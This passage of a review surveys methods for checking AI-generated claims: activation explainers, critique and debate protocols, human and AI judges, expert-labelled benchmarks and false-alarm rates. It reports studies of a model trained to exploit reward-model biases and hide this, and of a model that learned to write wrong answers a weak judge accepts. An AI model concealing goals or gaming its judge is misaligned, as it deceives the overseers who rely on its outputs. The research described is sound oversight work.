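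These cases show that NLAs can lead researchers to real causes, but not how often the explanations are right, because the researchers chose which cases to present. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the causes were easy to guess. They told two older Claude models about the behaviours above, except the one with the reward, and about another from the same paper, without giving them the explanations. For each behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

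They also measured the simulatability gain from NLAs on 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma 3 27B, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor, and found none. The explanations usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

NLAs did better when researchers had deliberately given a model a hidden objective, so that the correct answer was known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents to exploit the biases of its own reward system and conceal this. AI agents with an NLA could identify the cause of this behavior without access to the training data. But the verbalizer was itself a copy of the altered model, so its explanations may have reflected what the copy had learned as well as the activation. The result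 also depended on the layer, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the reward system.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that implanted objectives are easier to find because they appear in an explanation as content that is not in the prompt. An ordinary mistake is usually caused by something in the prompt, so seeing that cause in an explanation is not surprising.

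Šekrst and Geld propose testing claims about what a state does before relying on them in an audit. For the trial summary, a checker could change "is leaving this out" to "plans to include this" in the explanation and compare the two reconstructions. If the reconstructions are the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the original wording. If they differ, the checker can steer the model with the difference between them and see whether the summary now mentions severe pain. The checker should also try an edit that adds the words "severe pain" without mentioning any plan. If that edit works equally well, the experiment isn't evidence that the model had decided to leave the result out.

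## Can another model argue the error into the open?

A second model can sometimes point out an error that a judge would otherwise miss, if it is better than the judge at finding errors and the judge checks what it says. In two recent experiments, hearing two models argue improved people's answers about contested or unfamiliar scientific claims. The results for AI judges are mixed. Critique and debate require only the text of a claim and access to a second model, unlike tests of a model's internal state.

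### One critic

In *critique*, a second model looks for flaws in the first model's output, and a judge reads both. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. For the summary "The drug relieves pain", a useful critic would point out that the drug did no better than the placebo in severe pain. (The sceptic agent in SmoothScore has a similar job.)

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where a program can check the answers. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer, raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

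In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's points without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but anyone who wants to use a critic can first compare it with the judge on claims they already know to be true or false. One critique was enough, since removing the later rounds, in which the models replied to each other, made no measurable difference.

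An objection alone is weak evidence of an error, because models can find something to criticise in any claim. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models to review statistical claims, some of which contained impossible numbers. One claim gave a 95% interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones. At least 95% of their reviews identified the impossible interval, but at most 23% identified a p-value that was too small for the test that supposedly produced it.

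The models used this ability much less when they had to combine four conflicting sources into one estimate. Impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one interval suspicious but still gave the source significant weight. A separate critic that reviews each source may therefore catch errors that the model writing the summary lets through.

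Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check whether each source's numbers were consistent. They conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this conclusion, since its reliance on a source fell by similar amounts whether the statistics were valid or impossible. But Claude Opus 4.5 was more selective. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source completely), its reliance fell by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid.

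### Narrowing a claim to one point

In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too complex for people to answer alone. In the recursive version, each round focuses on one part of the previous claim until the dispute is small enough for the judge to check.

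Suppose a model called Alice defends the trial summary and another called Bob attacks it:

1. Alice claims that the trial shows the drug relieves long-standing back pain, whether moderate or severe.
2. Bob disputes the part about severe pain.
3. Alice replies that more patients with severe pain improved on the drug than on the placebo.
4. Bob answers that 8 of 20 improved in each group.
5. The judge reads that row of the results table and finds that Bob is right.

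The judge has read one row instead of 120 pairs of scores. The larger the dispute, the more reading the judge avoids. If the models split each claim into ten parts, and do this three times, there are 1,000 small claims, and the judge checks only one of them.

With 20 patients in each group, the result in that row is compatible with a difference of about 30 percentage points in either direction. The trial therefore doesn't support Alice's claim, but the drug may still work in severe pain. The judge has to understand this distinction as well as read the table. Alice could also reply that "the drug relieves pain" never meant all pain, in which case both sides would agree on the numbers and disagree only about what her claim meant.

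### A flaw that nobody can find

Recursive debate works only if Bob can tell which part to dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic in which he can't. Alice falsely claims that a very large number has no factors, and splits this into claims that there are none in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. A fast test can show that the number has factors without finding them, so Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

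This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and a general claim about research could have it too. Suppose Alice claims that all ten reports in a review are sound, and Bob has good evidence that one contains invented data, but neither knows which. If Bob picks a report at random, he has a 10% chance of finding the bad one. If Alice's defence of the bad report consists of ten more claims, only one of them false, and Bob again picks at random, his chance of finding the flaw falls to 1%.

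The judge can't solve this by believing Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps nearly always pass when checked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this problem also arose in earlier experiments.

### Prover-estimator debate

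Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published a protocol to deal with this problem in 2025. In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into subclaims.
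3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. Alice gains if these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice chooses the subclaim for the next round, ideally the one where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth, and they return to step 2 with that subclaim.
5. In the last round, the judge checks the remaining small claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer.

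Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's, and the stakes increase each round.

In the example of the ten reports, Bob estimates that exactly one is unsound but can't tell which, so he gives each a 0.9 probability of being sound and gives the main claim, that all ten are sound, a probability of 0. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 3. She then picks a report and says that 0.9 is too low.

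| What is true | Report Alice picks | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One report is unsound | A sound one (90% chance) | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| One report is unsound | The unsound one (10% chance) | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| All ten are sound | Any | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |

If Alice's claim is false, her average payoff is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If it is true, she gains 0.1 every time. Her average payoff is therefore higher when she is honest, even though Bob never finds the bad report. But with 1,000 reports the difference would be only 0.001, and detecting it would take a huge number of debates.

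The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore depends on a *stability* assumption. Suppose someone changes the correct answers to the subclaims at random, with each answer having at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of changing. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$P(\text{the verdict on the main claim changes})\leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. For the claim that all ten reports are sound, $\rho$ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each report is enough to overturn the claim.

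A claim about most of the evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 60 of 90 trials find that a drug works, and the main claim is that a majority do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. Bob can deny the claim outright only if his doubts about the 60 trials average at least 15/60, or 0.25, so Alice can pick a trial where he is wrong by at least that much. Here $\rho$ is 4. If only 50 of 99 trials supported the drug, one bad trial would overturn the majority, and $\rho$ would be 50.

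The theorem has two parts. If Alice knows the right answers and has a stable way to split the claim, she can guarantee herself an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of splitting. And for any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice answers correctly})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. Models that learn to maximise their payoff should therefore end up answering nearly all questions correctly. The second part doesn't require stability. If a true claim has only fragile arguments behind it, the protocol rejects it rather than risk accepting a false one.

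This result concerns training and holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any particular summary. It also assumes that the judge answers the small questions correctly. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

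A newer protocol provides a guarantee for each claim. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), Alice splits the claim and states which subclaims are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to dispute. If Alice falsely says that 60 of 90 trials support the drug when there is no majority, at least 15 of the 60 don't. Bob has at least a 25% chance of hitting one by picking at random, and ten independent attempts would catch her about 94% of the time ($1-0.75^{10}$). Each further level of splitting multiplies the number of attempts needed by about $\rho$. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

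Both papers are mathematical and include no experiments with language models. Their results suggest that debate works better for claims with many separate pieces of support than for claims that depend on every step of a long chain. For example, the claim that the drug relieves pain, based on 90 trials, could be the first kind, while a claim about how the drug works could easily be the second.

### Does debate make people more accurate?

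Most experiments before 2025 used questions about a story. Debate helped when the judge couldn't read the story, partly because the debaters quoted the relevant passages, and it helped less when the judge could read it. Two later experiments used claims closer to the ones people ask models about. Both compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

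In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, citing sources, and the participants could ask them questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological developments as topics and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Each of their 507 participants saw only one debate or consultancy.

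| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Much of debate's advantage in the COVID-19 study came from people keeping answers that were already right. When a lone consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of people who had started with the right one kept it. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates changed a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

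The larger gain in the 2026 study is less impressive than it looks. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that just made everyone guess would have raised its accuracy by about 9 points. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would put the 95% interval around the final accuracy of 57.6% at about 47% to 68%, so the result isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's answers after a debate, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing.

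Carro and colleagues also tested whether correcting one claim corrects the broader belief behind it. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about 1970s US policy towards them, then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy on the second question was 58.4%, with an interval from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the result is also consistent with guessing. Refuting one small claim may therefore leave a reader's broader belief unchanged.

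### AI judges

Debate had no consistent effect on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, barely changed the accuracy of most of the other large models, and reduced that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although this could be due to chance. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so a persuasive opponent had more right answers than wrong ones to overturn.

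Results for summaries are more encouraging. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had four copies of Llama 3 70B discuss whether a summary was faithful to its source. Two were assigned to start from the view that it was faithful, and the other two from the view that it wasn't. If they still disagreed after three rounds, further copies of the model decided. The table shows balanced accuracy on four sets of summaries.

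| Method | Meetings | Interviews | CNN news | BBC news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 68.2% | 56.2% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Debate without assigned views | 69.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 70.2% |
| Debate with assigned views | 75.1% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% |

Most of the gain came from assigning the copies their views, probably because they otherwise agreed too quickly. Copies with assigned views found more errors but also rejected more summaries that were faithful.

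Some of the disputes had no right answer because the sentence was ambiguous. Professional linguists found that 131 of 770 sentences from the meeting summaries had one reasonable reading that was faithful to the source and another that was not. A model that read the debate's arguments identified these sentences with a balanced accuracy of 71%. Looking for split verdicts among 41 repeated answers achieved 52%, about the same as guessing. Debate could reveal similar ambiguity in generics. If one side can defend "the drug relieves pain" as a claim about some patients and the other can refute it as a claim about all of them, the writer should add a quantifier instead of waiting for a verdict.

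Debate can't recover information that none of the models has. In *SLMJury* (2026), every debate among small judge models scored 0.69% to 3.29% below its best member working alone. Majority votes barely beat the best judge, which the paper attributes to the models making mostly the same errors.

A critic can also learn to win by misleading the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and did not fall afterwards. But this worked only when critiques were limited to 150 words. In early runs without a limit,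 the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments.

### Does more explanation make errors easier to see?

Critique and debate both assume that a judge who reads more arguments will judge better. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (April 2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues tested a simpler version of this assumption by asking whether a model's own justification helps a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They call this *error verifiability*.

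They first have a rater judge each answer without its justification. This gives four groups, because the answer can be right or wrong and the rater's verdict on it can be right or wrong. A rater then judges the answers with their justifications, and the score is the average accuracy across the groups:

$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\,(v_{\text{TP}}+v_{\text{FN}}+v_{\text{TN}}+v_{\text{FP}})$$

The first two terms cover right answers that the first rater accepted (TP) or rejected (FN), and the last two cover wrong answers that it rejected (TN) or accepted (FP). A rater that accepts everything scores 0.5, because it judges all of the right answers correctly and none of the wrong ones.

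In a test with 40 mathematics problems, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw no justification and 80.9% when they saw one. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that justifications do harm, but there was no sign that they helped. The other experiments used language models as raters, and their agreement with the students was moderate (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

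More accurate models did not write more useful justifications. Further training raised one small model's accuracy on school arithmetic by 56 percentage points with little effect on error verifiability. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to score lowest on this measure, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Another possible reason is that strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where any rater would struggle.

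They then rewrote the justifications of three small models without changing the answers. The table shows the range of changes in $v_{\text{bal}}$ across the models, with two sets of questions in each column.

| Rewrite | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Make it more structured, formal or simple | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Compare it with other answers to the question and point out disagreements | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
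| Have a stronger model check each statement and mark the doubtful ones | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Changing the style of the justification did not reliably help. Making the model's least confident answers sound uncertain didn't either, and it worked no better than making all of them sound uncertain. The rewrites that worked added information from outside the original justification. Comparing the model's answers helped in mathematics, where a wrong step often leads to a different result, but not with facts, which a model may get wrong the same way each time. The last method, which uses a stronger model, depends on that model being right, so its success is better evidence for the value of an independent check than for the value of explanation.

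Zhu and colleagues tested questions with a single right answer, but the same distinction applies to a general claim. Adding "since 36 of 60 patients improved" to "The drug relieves pain" may make the summary more convincing, but it doesn't help a reader find the error, because it leaves out the placebo and severe-pain results.

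## How can a detector be tested when the right answer is uncertain?

Researchers can compare a detector's verdicts with labels from experts, with errors they planted, or with labels that an auditor revises when a model's output contradicts them. Each kind of label has weaknesses that distort the detector's score. Even when the score is accurate, most of the detector's alarms will be false if errors are rare enough.

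### Experts checking claims in their own fields

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how often expert labels are right in *DeepFact*. They recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions about their own specialty. Research agents answered them with long reports, and each student chose the three they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so it apparently depends on only five students. The students labelled about 40 claims per report as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, using the wider research literature as well as the report's own sources.

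These claims included 143 hidden test claims with known answers, of which 120 contained a planted error and 23 were true. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. They felt confident but got only 87 of the 143 right, or 60.8%. If detectors were scored against the students' labels on these claims, a perfect detector would score 60.8%, and one that made exactly the same mistakes as the students would score 100%.

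Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%, so the students must have accepted many false ones. They missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, depending on how many true claims they wrongly rejected.

Huang and colleagues needed to be sure of the answer, so the true claims they used were narrow, such as a single statistic, and had an explicit citation. The test can therefore show that experts accept false generalisations, but it can't measure how often they reject sound ones.

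### How to plant an error

Nobody knows in advance which statements in a real document are wrong, so researchers can't directly measure a detector's recall on real documents. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) makes this point about data collected from research papers. Researchers can measure recall on errors they plant themselves, because they know exactly how many there are.

Huang and colleagues studied the mistakes in real reports written by research agents and grouped them by whether they arose in collecting evidence, analysing it or generalising from it. They then altered sentences from the reports to introduce similar mistakes. These examples are shortened.

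| Error | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | Guo's study is about mobile resistance genes and Forsberg's is about less mobile ones | The two studies change places |
| Wrong number | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One per 300 cells |
| Missing qualification | Perseverance, motivation and age all played a part in language learners' listening scores | Perseverance was the main factor, and the other two had little influence |

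Their error types also include extending a result to a different population, treating a correlation as a cause, and reversing cause and effect. The researchers only had to confirm that each change made the sentence wrong, which is much easier than checking an unfamiliar claim. About a month after the main study, the students saw how the hidden claims had been made and agreed with 99.3% of the intended labels.

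### Letting models dispute the labels

Huang and colleagues then used the students as auditors, in a procedure they call *Audit-then-Score*:

1. Experts label every claim to create the first version of the benchmark.
2. A model, the challenger, labels the same claims. Where it disagrees with the benchmark, it submits its verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor compares the evidence on both sides and accepts the new label only if the challenger's case is stronger.
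4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger's score is its agreement with that version.

The next table shows the students' accuracy on the hidden claims as the challengers became stronger. SmolAgents is a general-purpose search agent, and DeepFact-Eval is a verifier that Huang and colleagues built.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy |
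|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 66% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 8% | About 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 6% | 90.9% |

Accuracy rose by 30 points, and the extra expert time was about half of what the original labelling had taken. Some of the gain could come from the students becoming more suspicious, since most of the hidden claims were false. But suspicion alone can't explain a score of 130 out of 143, because rejecting every claim would have scored only 120. The extra time may also have helped, since no comparison group checked the claims again without a model.

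Huang and colleagues estimate that auditing a random three quarters of the disputes would have produced almost the same final accuracy, 89.5%, but that auditing only a quarter would have reduced it to 76.2%.

### Could a persuasive model make the labels worse?

A challenger could win a dispute with a convincing argument for the wrong answer. In the first audit, the model was wrong about 23 hidden claims that the students had labelled correctly. The students kept the right label for 19 of them and changed 4 to the wrong one. They also corrected 32 of their own mistakes after seeing the model's correct verdict, so the challenges fixed many more labels than they spoiled. But this model was the weakest of the three challengers, and a stronger one might argue better for the wrong answers it still gives.

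Shared mistakes were a larger problem. After the first audit, 28 labels were still wrong, and for 16 of them the model had made the same mistake as the student. An audit of disputed labels misses these errors because the challenger agrees with the wrong label.

Repeated revision could also gradually adapt the labels to the challengers' way of reasoning. Huang and colleagues plan to monitor accuracy on the hidden claims and to have experts review the benchmark again whenever models have changed more than 5% of its labels. The expert review is probably the more important safeguard. For example, if the challengers accept "X is the most promising method" whenever several papers call X promising, labels for such claims could become too lenient without lowering accuracy on the hidden claims, because the true hidden claims are all narrow.

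Huang and colleagues also replaced the human auditors with models. For every pair of agents they tried, having one audit the other gave more accurate labels than the audited agent had produced alone. But all three agents ran on OpenAI models, which may share blind spots. Several copies of one model offer even less protection. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the errors of repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. If $n$ votes have correlation $\rho$, they are worth roughly

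$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes, so five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04.

### How DeepFact-Eval compares with other verifiers

DeepFact-Eval uses the whole report to interpret a sentence. It then searches for relevant documents, summarises them, and generates follow-up questions about details the summaries may have left out. If the evidence isn't sufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

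Huang and colleagues compared it with SAFE and VeriScore, which check subclaims against search results, and with FIRE, which keeps searching until its confidence is high enough. They also adapted GPT-Researcher, an agent for writing research reports, to check claims. All the verifiers in the table used GPT-4.1. The last column is a rough estimate from the published accuracy and recall.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
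|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | About 75% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | About 80% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | About 60% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | About 25% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | About 75% |

A detector that accepted every claim would score about 60%, more than SAFE. SAFE found about as many of the unsupported claims as DeepFact-Eval, but it also rejected most of the supported ones, probably in part because Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as failed if any of its subclaims failed. DeepFact-Eval therefore does better mainly because it recognises more of the supported claims. It costs $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduces this to $0.21 per claim, with an accuracy of 76.3%.

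The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval, because it was the challenger in the last two rounds and its arguments had already changed some of the labels. Results on other datasets are a useful check. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the existing labels on 84.6% of 188 scientific claims from SciFact. After experts examined the disagreements, Huang and colleagues raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7%. However, examining only disagreements can hardly lower a verifier's score, because it doesn't reveal cases where the verifier and the label are both wrong.

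One of the disputed labels was an overgeneralisation. SciFact labels the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true, but the supporting study's finding of no convincing association applied only to common variants of that gene. A rare mutation was more frequent among patients with cancer than among controls (0.7% against 0.4%), although the difference could have been due to chance. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim, which counted as an error until the experts looked at the evidence.

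### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Studies of computer code suggest that planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) asked twelve models to review hardware designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs. A planted bug often changed a single symbol, whereas the real bugs were part of code that another model had written to look right.

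*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap in answers based on database queries. Checks by an LLM judge led the system to withhold 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. Even the higher figures overstate how well the system detects planted errors, because it had already withheld a third or more of those answers before the errors were planted.

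The difficulty also depends on which model writes the false claims. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a paper supported a claim about its findings. GPT-4o scored 98.6% on claims written by OpenAI's o3 but 86.9% on claims written by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3's score also fell, from 99.0% to 89.0%, so the drop was not limited to OpenAI's models.

None of these comparisons isolates overgeneralisation. Researchers who plant an overgeneralisation may leave nearby sentences that contradict it, while a model that overgeneralises by itself may make the whole paragraph consistent with it. If so, tests with planted errors would overstate how well detectors find overgeneralisations. The students' results show that planted errors can still be hard for people to find. A fair test would report recall separately for planted errors and for real ones that experts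 have confirmed.

### What the usual datasets test

Many verifiers are tested on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of nine datasets of claims and source documents. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 examples from this collection. They then classified the reasoning in the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the dataset's label.

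The most common method by far was to find a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim. Combining information from several places was much rarer overall, although one dataset of news summaries required it about half the time. Checking a series of steps was required in at most about 0.9% of the examples in any dataset. A high score on this collection therefore mainly shows that a verifier can find the right passage and match it to the claim. That is enough for most specific claims, but not for a claim like "the drug relieves pain".

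Matching can fail even on a simple fact. One document said that water boils at 212°F, and a specialised verifier rejected the claim that it boils at 100°C.

Rao and Callison-Burch may underestimate how much reasoning the collection requires. They left out the 21% of examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, which probably included many of the harder ones. GPT-4o-mini's explanations also show how that model justified its verdict, and another verifier might need to combine more evidence to reach the same verdict.

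### Do LLM judges accept too many claims?

Some do, but others mostly reject correct work. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time:

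$$0.925\times 0.96+0.075\times 0.25\approx 0.91$$

Accepting everything would score 92.5%. The judge's balanced accuracy, by contrast, would be about 60%, which reveals the problem.

A majority vote of all 14 models, which date from 2023 to 2025, caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. A rule that rejected any item rejected by at least four models caught 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

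Wu and colleagues' measurements show that mainly small models are too willing to accept plausible claims, although the researchers also describe leading models this way. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 18% of the false claims about a paper's findings, Gemma 3 12B accepted 6%, and GPT-4o accepted 0.2%. GPT-4o rejected 2.6% of the true claims, so it was slightly too strict on this test. The false claims may have been too easy to reject for the test to reveal leniency in the strongest models.

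In *RTLReviewBench*, reviewers were mainly too strict, rejecting 21% to 22% of the correct designs. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) found that older models could be both too lenient and too strict. They called more false claims true when shown the scientific study that the claim misrepresented. But when asked to look for fallacies, they reported them in 78% to 99% of true claims.

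The prompt can change how strict an LLM judge is. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) put example verdicts in a judge's prompt. The judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did when most of the examples were acceptances, but its acceptance rate stayed close to theirs when most were rejections. Anyone who uses an LLM judge should therefore measure how often it accepts wrong claims and rejects right ones, using the same prompt and kind of claim as in real use.

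### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 9.5% of claims are wrong, as in the set of claims about novels that Kim and colleagues used to test detectors. Suppose also that a detector flags 80% of the wrong claims and clears 90% of the right ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.095\times 0.8}{0.095\times 0.8+0.905\times 0.1}\approx 0.46$$

More than half of the alarms are false because right claims far outnumber wrong ones. The next table shows the same detector's results on 10,000 claims at different error rates.

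| Claims that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2,160 | 540 | 730 | 75% |
| 9.5% | 760 | 190 | 905 | 46% |
| 3% | 240 | 60 | 970 | 20% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7% |

The top row uses the rate of unsupported claims in *DeepFact*'s test set, leaving out the planted errors. Huang and colleagues chose important and doubtful claims, so the rate for whole reports is probably lower.

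If 1% of claims were wrong, a system that automatically deleted every flagged claim would delete about 12 correct claims for each wrong one. A person should therefore check flagged claims before they are deleted. If each check takes 20 minutes, a reviewer would find one error every 4.5 hours. This is slow, but the detector is still useful because checking claims at random would take about 33 hours per error. If 9.5% of claims were wrong, the reviewer would find an error every 44 minutes.

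When errors are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few errors. If 1% of claims are wrong, a detector that catches every error but also flags 10% of correct claims will have only 9% of its alarms correct. If it instead catches 80% of errors and flags 1% of correct claims, 45% of its alarms will be correct.

Requiring two detectors to agree would also help if their mistakes were independent. If 9.5% of claims were wrong, 87% of the claims flagged by both detectors would be actual errors, but the detectors would jointly flag only 64% of all errors. The improvement would be smaller if both detectors tended to flag the same correct claims.

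The share of claims that a detector flags is also a poor estimate of how many are wrong. At an error rate of 9.5%, the detector flags 16.65% of claims. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that uses the detector's known error rates. For this example, it is

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-0.1}{0.8+0.9-1}=\frac{0.1665-0.1}{0.7}=0.095$$

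The 0.1 is the share of correct claims that the detector flags. Researchers have to estimate these rates from a sample that people have labelled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, they need about 200 labelled answers to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

This correction can mislead if the 80% detection rate comes from planted errors. If the detector catches only half of the real errors, it would flag 13.8% of claims, and the formula would give an error rate of 5.4% instead of the true 9.5%. Only 34% of the alarms would be correct, and reviewers would miss 475 errors in 10,000 claims instead of the expected 190.

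A program can also save reviewers' time by confirming some of the claims. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, did this for numbers in papers written by AI agents. Their program looks for each number in the agent's files and checks whether it comes from the right experiment. It confirmed about a quarter of the numbers, and human annotators agreed with 78 of those 85 confirmations. But the annotators could also trace 57% to 72% of the numbers the program had not confirmed. Unconfirmed numbers therefore need a human check, and in this sample most of them were right.
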